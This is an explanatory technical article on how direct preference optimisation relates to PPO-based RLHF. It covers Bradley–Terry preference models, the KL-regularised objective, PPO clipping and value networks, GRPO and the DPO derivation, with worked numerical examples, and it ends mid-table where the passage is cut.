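# Direct preference optimisation and proximal policy optimisation: how the two fine-tuning objectives relate

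## Preference data and the goal both methods share

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are methods for fine-tuning a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, on judgements about which of its outputs are better. Developers apply them after the model has learned from a large body of text or images, when its output is fluent but not reliably what people want. Both methods can be derived from the same goal of raising a reward (a number that scores each output) while keeping the model close to the version that fine-tuning started from.

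PPO is an optimisation algorithm, while DPO is a loss function. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. They tested it on simulated robots and Atari video games. Programmers can use PPO to raise any reward that a computer can calculate, whether or not it reflects human preferences. The DPO loss measures how badly a model fits a set of labelled comparisons, and any standard gradient-based optimiser can reduce it. The fair comparison is therefore between DPO and two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (two-stage RLHF), the whole procedure in which PPO is usually used. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then run PPO to optimise the generative model against it.

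### The model as a probability distribution

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and a sampling program draws one of them. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

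π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The model defines a probability distribution π over all possible responses to a prompt. An image generator likewise defines a distribution over images given a caption. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, which moves probability from some outputs to others. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a "policy", and in this field the policy is the generative model being trained.

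The reference model, written π₀, is a copy of the model from the start of this training, with its parameters kept fixed so that we can measure how far the policy has moved from it. For chatbots, the reference model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of two outputs for one prompt and a label marking which one a judge preferred. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new deadline. The other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. The label marks the polite response as the preferred one.

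Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, collected comparisons rather than scores because they found early on that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests. They asked each labeller to pick the best of four texts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers rank between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. According to Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most of the popular datasets for training with DPO and its variants now take their labels from a strong AI model rather than from people.

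Judges disagree, even after training. The labellers whom Ouyang and colleagues employed agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A usable theory of preference data therefore has to predict the chance of each verdict, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons of any sort. It assumes that every output y has a reward r(x, y), a single number, and that

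P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives more than 0.99. Chess ratings work in a similar way: the difference between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one will beat the other.

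The Bradley–Terry formula also follows from a model of how a judge makes mistakes. In the version Zeng and colleagues set out, a judge perceives each output's reward plus a random error and picks the output with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the chance of each choice is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every output for a prompt would not change its predictions. The size of the difference matters because it equals the logarithm of the odds that the higher-reward output is chosen.

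This is a modelling assumption, and researchers have adjusted it where it fitted badly. Under the plain formula, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in reward grows, but people who work through hundreds of comparisons sometimes pick the wrong one even when the answer is obvious. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) allowed for this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random.

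### The KL-regularised objective

Both methods seek a high average reward over the policy's outputs while keeping the policy near the reference model. If average reward were the only goal, the best policy would give all its probability to the top-scoring response for each prompt. When the reward is estimated from a limited number of comparisons, that response may be a strange one that no judge ever saw. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for staying near the reference model. It keeps the policy among outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in those outputs. Ziegler and colleagues had a further reason in one of their tasks. Their labellers judged only the style of a passage, and closeness to the original model kept the text coherent and on topic.

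The standard measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. In words: draw a response from the policy, ask how many times likelier it is under the policy than under the reference model, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

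Swapping the two distributions generally changes the KL divergence, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In the order above, the divergence stays finite if the policy drops some of the reference model's responses, but it is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response the reference model rules out.

The KL-regularised objective combines the two aims. The task is to find the policy π that maximises

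E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E denotes the average over prompts x from a dataset and responses y drawn from the policy, and the KL term is likewise averaged over the prompts. The positive number β sets the price of divergence in units of reward. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model even when better-scoring responses are available. A small β lets it move a long way for a modest gain, and as β approaches zero the objective turns back into plain reward maximisation.

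The developer chooses β. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for summarising Reddit posts. In other experiments they set a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training to reach it. When they trained a model to write cheerful continuations of stories, the target was 10 nats over passages of about 24 tokens. At that divergence, a typical passage from the policy is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times more likely under the policy than under the original model. They also found that allowing a larger divergence raised the reward but made the text less natural.

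### A three-response example

A case small enough to work by hand has one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. Each response has a true reward, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the rewards of any two responses into the probability that a judge prefers one to the other.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 |

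B is the best response, but the reference model produces A more often. The chance that a judge prefers B to A is σ(2 − 1) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, so in a hundred comparisons of this pair, judges would pick the worse response about 27 times. Two independent judges would agree only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). The chance that A beats C is also 0.73, since the gap is again 1, and B beats C with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

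The reference model's expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.1. Its divergence from itself is zero, so it scores 1.1 on the objective for any β. A policy that always answers B has an expected reward of 2 and a divergence from the reference model of log(1 / 0.3) ≈ 1.20 nats. A milder policy gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
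|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.1 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Milder shift towards B | 1.5 | 0.19 | 1.31 | 1.48 |
| Always B | 2.0 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.88 |

At β = 1, the milder shift scores highest on the objective, and answering B every time scores worse than no training. At β = 0.1, the penalty for divergence is small, so always answering B scores well above the other two.

### Two routes to the same goal

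In two-stage RLHF, developers first train the reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. They adjust it until its scores, when put through the Bradley–Terry formula, give high probability to the verdicts in the preference pairs. The second stage does not use these pairs. Instead, the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes small changes to the policy that raise the score minus the KL penalty. The updated policy then generates the next batch. Training on outputs sampled from the current policy is called online. The prompts in this stage need no human labels because the reward model replaces the human judges.

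DPO uses neither a separate reward model nor sampling from the policy during training. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution to the KL-regularised objective, a formula that gives the best policy for any reward. Rearranging the formula gives the reward for which any particular policy would be best, up to a constant that cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that contains only the policy, the reference model and the preference pairs. Training then resembles training an ordinary classifier. For each pair, the optimiser raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. The dataset stays fixed throughout, so the basic method is offline.

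### Origins

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind brought learning from pairwise human choices to deep reinforcement learning, using Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long, a network learned a reward from their choices, and the agent trained on that reward. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough to teach it complex tasks. The researchers used advantage actor-critic and trust region policy optimisation as the optimisers, both of which are related to PPO.

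Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to text in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. They used PPO as the optimiser and added the KL penalty, which they took from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. After the model was fine-tuned on 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the aim was positive sentiment, and 86% when it was vivid description.

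In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the recipe to a broad range of customers' requests and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts, trained the reward model on rankings of answers to 33,000, and ran PPO on another 31,000. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later that year OpenAI trained ChatGPT by the same methods but collected the data slightly differently.

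Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023 and tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. According to Lambert, it had little visible influence for some months, until the developers of the open models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 found that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller steps in training). It then became a standard tool for open models. Lambert's September 2026 edition describes preference tuning as one of several stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

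## How PPO optimises a learned reward

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model r̂ in two-stage RLHF is usually a copy of the supervised fine-tuned language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Write y⁺ for the preferred response in a pair and y⁻ for the rejected one. Training minimises

L(r̂) = −E[log σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻))],

where E is the average over the preference pairs. The quantity inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability of the verdict that the judge gave. Minimising the loss is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation, which finds the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable.

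In the three-response example, judges prefer B to A 73% of the time. A reward model that scores B one point above A has an average loss of 0.58 on this pair. The loss is lowest at this gap, which is the true one, and rises to 0.69 for equal scores and 0.67 for a gap of two points. Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, it does not determine their absolute level. Ziegler and colleagues set the level and scale by normalising scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's outputs. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that their labellers' own example answers had an average score of 0.

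Ouyang and colleagues also had trouble with overfitting, because their rankings put the same response into several pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs for a prompt together instead. The resulting models had 72.4% accuracy in predicting the preferences of the labellers they had learned from, and 69.6% for a held-out group. The labellers agreed with one another at about the same rate.

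### Sampling, scoring and the per-token penalty

The reward model gives a single score to each response the policy generates, but PPO adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens and so needs a reward for every token. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the usual construction. Let sₜ stand for the prompt together with the tokens before position t. The reward for token t is

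rₜ = −β log [π(yₜ | sₜ) / π₀(yₜ | sₜ)],

and the last token also receives the score r̂(x, y) of the whole response. The logarithms of the token probabilities add up to the logarithm of the response's probability, so the token rewards sum to

r̂(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

The average of this sum over the policy's own responses is the KL-regularised objective, with the learned reward in place of the true one. When a token is less likely under the policy than under the reference model, its penalty is negative and acts as a small bonus. Only the average penalty is guaranteed to be zero or more.

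### The policy gradient

To improve the policy, the optimiser needs the gradient of the objective, the direction in which small changes to the parameters raise it fastest. The objective is a sum over all possible responses, far too many to list, but an identity makes it possible to estimate the gradient from samples. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient of the sum becomes an average over responses drawn from the policy:

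∇J = E[(r̂(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]) ∇log π(y | x)].

The penalty depends on π, so differentiating it adds a term, −β E[∇log π(y | x)]. That term is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The gradient therefore raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its penalised reward.

This rule would make every sampled response with a positive reward more likely, even a poor one, so the updates would be correct only when averaged over many samples. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the average penalised reward for the prompt, makes the gradient estimates much less noisy without changing their expected value. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

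For the milder policy from the example (0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for A, B and C), with β = 1 and a reward model that matches the true rewards, the penalised rewards are 1.51, 1.31 and 0.69. Their average under the policy is 1.31, so the advantages are about +0.20, 0 and −0.61. The update mainly moves probability from C to A, even though B has the highest reward, because the policy has already doubled B's probability and the resulting penalty brings B's penalised reward down to the average.

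### Advantages and the value network

A response may contain hundreds of tokens and receive one score. To judge the tokens separately, PPO trains a value network V, also called a critic, which predicts from a partial response the total reward still to come. The reward model differs from it in scoring only finished responses. The difference between successive predictions estimates how much each token helped:

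δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Generalised advantage estimation combines these differences into

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 (many implementations for language models also omit the discount on later rewards that general reinforcement learning uses). Suppose a response has three tokens and a final reward of 1, and leave the KL penalty aside. Before the three tokens, the value network predicts 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4. The differences are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.6. With λ = 0 these are the advantages, and the second token counts as a mistake because the predicted reward fell after it. With λ = 1 the advantages are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, each the final reward minus the prediction before that token. The second token then counts as a success.

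A small λ gives less noisy estimates but relies on the value network's predictions, which may be wrong. At λ = 1 the network serves only as a baseline, so its errors add noise but no systematic bias. The network learns alongside the policy by minimising the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed. Ouyang and colleagues initialised it from the reward model.

### The clipped objective

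Generating text is expensive, so PPO makes several updates from each batch. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that produced the samples, π_old. The algorithm corrects for this by weighting each token by the probability ratio

ρₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_old(yₜ | sₜ).

The ratio starts at 1 for every token. If the optimiser simply maximised the average of ρₜAₜ, it could raise the objective by pushing the ratios to extremes, where a batch from the old policy is a poor guide. Schulman and colleagues proposed maximising instead

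E[min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ)],

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest endpoint. With their preferred setting, ε = 0.2, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Value used | Push on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| −1 | 1.4 | −1.4 | −1.2 | −1.4 | Down |
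| +1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Up |
| −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

If a token has an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.4, it was a good choice and has already become 40% more likely. The objective stays at 1.2 however much further the ratio rises, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. If the advantage is −1 instead, a bad token has become 40% more likely, which can happen because all tokens share the same parameters and an update that favours one can raise the probability of another. Holding this term at −1.2 would also flatten the objective and remove the gradient needed to correct the error. Taking the minimum keeps the value at −1.4, so the next update still lowers the token's probability.

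The clip removes the incentive to push a ratio past 1.2, but a large step or the combined effect of other tokens can still carry it there. The clip has no effect when training makes only one update per batch, because every ratio is then exactly 1. Schulman and colleagues ran tests on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

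### Clipping and the KL penalty

PPO for language models restrains the policy in two ways. Clipping compares the policy with π_old, the version that generated the current batch. A token with a probability of 0.01 could become 20% more likely with every batch without leaving the clip interval, and after 20 batches its probability would be 0.38. The KL penalty compares the policy with the fixed reference model, so by then it would subtract β log 38, or about 3.6β, from the reward each time the policy chose that token.

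In the original PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty as an alternative to clipping. This penalty can be confused with the one for leaving the reference model, but it measured divergence from π_old and so, like clipping, limited individual updates. Only the penalty for leaving the reference model belongs to the KL-regularised objective, which DPO shares. Clipping is part of how PPO searches for a maximum. DPO has no counterpart to clipping because it does not reuse samples from an earlier version of the policy.

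In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran PPO with the clip but mostly without the KL penalty. Divergence from the initial policy kept growing throughout training, roughly with the square of the number of steps. They noted that PPO's limit on each update indirectly slows this growth.

### Models in memory

The full procedure involves four models.

| Model | Task | Changes during PPO? |
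|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates responses | Yes |
| Value network | Predicts reward from partial responses | Yes |
| Reward model | Scores complete responses | No |
| Reference model | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | No |

The two models being trained need the most memory because the optimiser keeps running statistics for each of their parameters. Implementations differ in how they build the value network. The pseudocode in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) attaches it to the policy as an extra output, which saves memory. *T1* (2026), which describes training an agent that uses the command line, uses a separate network the same size as the policy.

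### Where the procedure breaks

PPO maximises the learned reward even where that reward is wrong. Suppose that few comparisons in the three-response example involved C, and that the reward model mistakenly scores C 4 instead of 0. At β = 1, the policy that maximises the objective produces C 75% of the time, and its true average reward is 0.40, well below the reference model's 1.1. Raising β to 5 reduces C's share to 30% and brings the true average back up to 1.0.

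Gao and colleagues measured this effect, known as reward over-optimisation. Human verdicts would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for the human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used them to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When PPO optimised a policy against one of these, the gold score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score closely followed

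gold reward = d (a − b log d),

where a and b are fitted constants. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and so a later and higher peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

The same experiments cast some doubt on the KL penalty as a remedy. For a given divergence, runs with the penalty reached the same gold score as runs without it, so its effect resembled stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their settings. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that lowering the penalty coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.0325 helped when training against a 70-billion-parameter reward model, but not against smaller ones.

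How far a policy can safely move also depends on the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a rule for a simplified model in which responses have independent, normally distributed rewards. The attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence in nats. The rule closely fitted their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, although these selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of using PPO. Under this rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which doubles the useful divergence but raises the attainable gain by only about 41%.

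The value network causes a different set of problems. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, checked its predictions on mathematics problems by sampling many continuations from the same partial answer and counting how often they succeeded. The success rate often jumped between one reasoning step and the next, while the predictions stayed almost flat. In their set-up every token in a response had the same training target R, the final reward. The average squared error over the tokens then splits into two parts,

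(v̄ − R)² + variance of the predictions within the response,

where v̄ is the average prediction. The second part directly penalises the network for distinguishing good steps from bad ones. Training it on only three well-separated tokens per response cut the error by between 11% and 36%, depending on the point in the response, and improved the resulting policies.

PPO is also sensitive to its settings. In one set of runs in *T1*, the value network's explained variance was −39 when its learning rate was 10 times the policy's, and 0.11 when it was 20 times the policy's. Perfect predictions would score 1, and a negative score means the predictions are worse than a constant guess. *EasyPPO* (2026) identifies the value network as a major source of instability and reports that changing only its training improved the best scores over standard PPO by 15% in coding, 9% in search and 2% in mathematics.

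### Group-relative policy optimisation

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the value network. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and gives two reasons for the change. The value network is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when only the last token has a score. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of response i, with reward Rᵢ, is

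Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If one of four answers is correct and has a reward of 1 while the others have 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.58. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it does not distinguish good steps from bad ones within that answer. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the prompt provides no signal for improving the policy.

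GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio, clip and KL penalty, but it adds the penalty directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from each token's reward. Dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards changes the balance between reward and penalty. If that standard deviation is 0.1, the division makes the reward term ten times larger, which has about the same effect as dividing β by ten for that prompt. Some variants leave the division out.

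DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question with β = 0.04. The model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, dropping the value network frees close to half of a run's memory.

### How far GRPO has replaced PPO

In openly published work, GRPO and related methods have become the usual choice, especially for tasks whose answers a program can check. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write that the open-source community has "largely abandoned critics" (value networks) since early 2025, when DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, which proposes using several small critics, likewise describes most recent methods as avoiding critics, mainly for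 practical reasons. These accounts do not show what the largest companies use for their own models. GRPO also replaces only part of PPO, since it keeps PPO's sampling loop and usually its clip.

Value networks have regained some favour in 2026, particularly for agents that take many steps to finish a task. Wei and colleagues compared how PPO and GRPO estimate advantages in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, using the same update rule for both. PPO generally led when each update used few samples, and GRPO caught up as the batches grew. On command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 using about a quarter of the computing time, but at 2,048 attempts GRPO needed 18–29% less time than PPO. The command-line results come from a single training run per setting,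 and PPO's value network was given the tests that graded each task, which standard PPO does not provide.

Many recent runs also omit the KL penalty, which matters more for the comparison with DPO than the loss of the value network. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves it out of a GRPO variant to encourage exploration, *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) does the same, and Li and colleagues set β to zero in their PPO experiments. The clip still slows each update, but nothing in the objective ties the policy to the reference model. These runs maximise reward alone, which is a different goal from the KL-penalised one that DPO starts from.

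## How DPO turns the same goal into a classification loss

### The best policy for a given reward

PPO approaches the maximum of the KL-regularised objective through many small updates. Rafailov and colleagues began instead with an exact formula for the policy at that maximum. The derivation assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, which a real network can only approximate. For one prompt x, the objective is

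Σ π(y | x) [r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))].

Taking out a factor of −β and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

−β Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / (π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))].

This would be a KL divergence multiplied by −β if the terms π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) summed to 1 over all responses. They generally do not. Their sum is called the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

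Dividing each term by Z(x) produces a proper probability distribution,

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy does not affect the first term. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only policy that reaches the maximum, and its score is β log Z(x). The same argument applies to every prompt.

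The best policy, π*, gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), with the results rescaled to sum to 1. This formula is older than DPO. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about which responses are good, the reward as evidence, and π* as the updated belief. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the same formula and describes PPO and GRPO as optimising approximations of the objective.

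The formula alone does not provide a model that can generate text. Computing Z(x) requires scoring every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token responses.

### Solving the three-response example

The sum is easy to compute with three responses. At β = 1, the products of reference probability and exp(reward) are 0.5 × e ≈ 1.36 for A, 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.22 for B and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for C. They add up to Z ≈ 3.78, and dividing each product by Z gives the best policy.

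| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

At β = 1 the best policy scores log 3.78 ≈ 1.33 on the objective, slightly more than the 1.31 for the milder shift towards B considered earlier. It still gives A a probability of 0.36, even though B has a higher reward, because A was more likely than B under the reference model.

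Halving β weakens the penalty for diverging from the reference model. A reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of B against A by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5. The odds therefore rise from 0.6 under the reference model to 1.6 at β = 1 and 4.4 at β = 0.5. The lower β raises the expected reward from 1.53 to 1.80, but it also increases the KL divergence from 0.21 to 0.59 nats.

### From the policy back to the reward

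Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. Any policy π has one, whether or not it is optimal for anything:

u(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

The implicit reward is positive for responses that the policy produces more often than the reference model does, and negative for those it produces less often. For the best policy at β = 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33. Each is 1.33 below the true reward because β log Z is 1.33. At β = 0.5, the implicit rewards are −0.50, 0.50 and −1.50. The gap between B and A is 1 at both values of β, the same as the gap between their true rewards.

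The Bradley–Terry formula needs only this gap. When one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, β log Z(x) appears in both and cancels. The chance that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is therefore

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(β log [π*(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [π*(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)]).

The intractable sum cancels, leaving only probabilities that a language model can compute in one pass over the text. This cancellation requires that the preference model use only differences in reward and that both responses answer the same prompt. If the responses answered different prompts, two different partition functions would remain in the formula.

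### The loss

DPO replaces the unknown π* with the policy π being trained and chooses its parameters by maximum likelihood. The loss is

L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])],

where the symbols have the same meaning as in the reward-model loss. Inside the logistic function is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The expression is the loss for fitting a reward model, with the implicit reward u in place of the network's score r̂. It is also the standard loss of a binary classifier whose task is to say which response won.

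For each pair, the training program needs the log-probability of each response under both the policy and the reference model. When training starts, the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted probability of each recorded preference is 0.5, and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the gap between their implicit rewards becomes β log 4. At β = 1, the predicted probability rises to 0.80 and the loss falls to 0.22. At β = 0.1, the same change raises the predicted probability only to 0.53, and the loss is still 0.63.

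A smaller β requires a bigger change in the policy to fit the same preferences. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 between two responses means that the policy's odds of producing the better one over the other must be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

Developers cannot tell from the loss which β is better, so they have to choose by looking at what the trained policies produce. In the three-response example, the best policies for β = 1 and β = 0.5 both predict that B beats A 73% of the time, and both have a loss of 0.58 on that pair, which is also the lowest loss a reward model can reach. In two-stage RLHF, developers can keep the reward model and rerun PPO with a new β, but in DPO a new β changes the loss function.

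### Rewards that differ only by prompt

Comparisons leave the absolute level of the rewards open, but Rafailov and colleagues showed that this does no harm, because the level does not affect the best policy. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x).

Equivalent rewards give the same Bradley–Terry probabilities and the same optimal policy. Adding 10 to the reward of every response in the example multiplies each product in the calculation and Z by e^(10/β), so the probabilities stay at 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05 for β = 1.

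Reward functions therefore fall into classes whose members all have the same optimal policy. For a given β and reference model, exactly one member of each class has Z(x) = 1 for every prompt. This member is the implicit reward of the class's optimal policy, and subtracting β log Z(x) from any other member produces it. In the example at β = 1, β log Z(x) is 1.33, so the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 become −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33.

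The result means that DPO can fit any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can, even though it writes the reward as a log-ratio of two models. This holds if the reference model gives every response some probability and the policy can be any distribution, because every class of equivalent rewards then contains one reward of this form. With networks of limited capacity, the two methods can differ in which preferences they fit.

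Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, used the same correspondence to compare the solutions of the two methods. The lowest possible DPO loss equals the lowest possible reward-model loss on the same pairs. If developers fit a reward model perfectly and then find the exact best policy for it, that policy also minimises the DPO loss. But if some responses never appear in the pairs, a policy can minimise the DPO loss without being the best policy for any perfectly fitted reward model.

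### The DPO gradient and the policy gradient

The optimiser's updates follow from differentiating the loss. The reference model is constant, so only the policy's log-probabilities contribute:

∇L_DPO = −β E[σ(u(x, y⁻) − u(x, y⁺)) (∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x))].

A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The logistic factor scales the step and equals the probability, under the policy's implicit reward, that the rejected response is better. The factor is about 0.05 when the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly by a margin of 3, so the pair has little influence, and about 0.95 when it ranks the pair wrongly by the same margin.

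This weighting gives training a stopping point. Suppose that B wins 73 of 100 comparisons with A. Once the gap in implicit reward is 1, each of the 73 verdicts for B has a weight of 0.27, and each of the 27 verdicts for A has a weight of 0.73. The two totals are equal, so the policy stops changing. Rafailov and colleagues also tried an unlikelihood loss, which raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without this weighting, but it produced meaningless text on summarisation.

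The policy gradient also adjusts the log-probabilities of responses, but it uses different responses and weights. *DeepSeekMath* compares fine-tuning methods in this way, by the source of their data and the coefficient on each output's gradient. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) writes DPO as a policy gradient whose "advantage" is β times the logistic factor, positive for the preferred response and negative for the rejected one.

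| | Policy gradient, as in PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in each update | Samples from the current or a very recent policy | Pairs from a fixed dataset |
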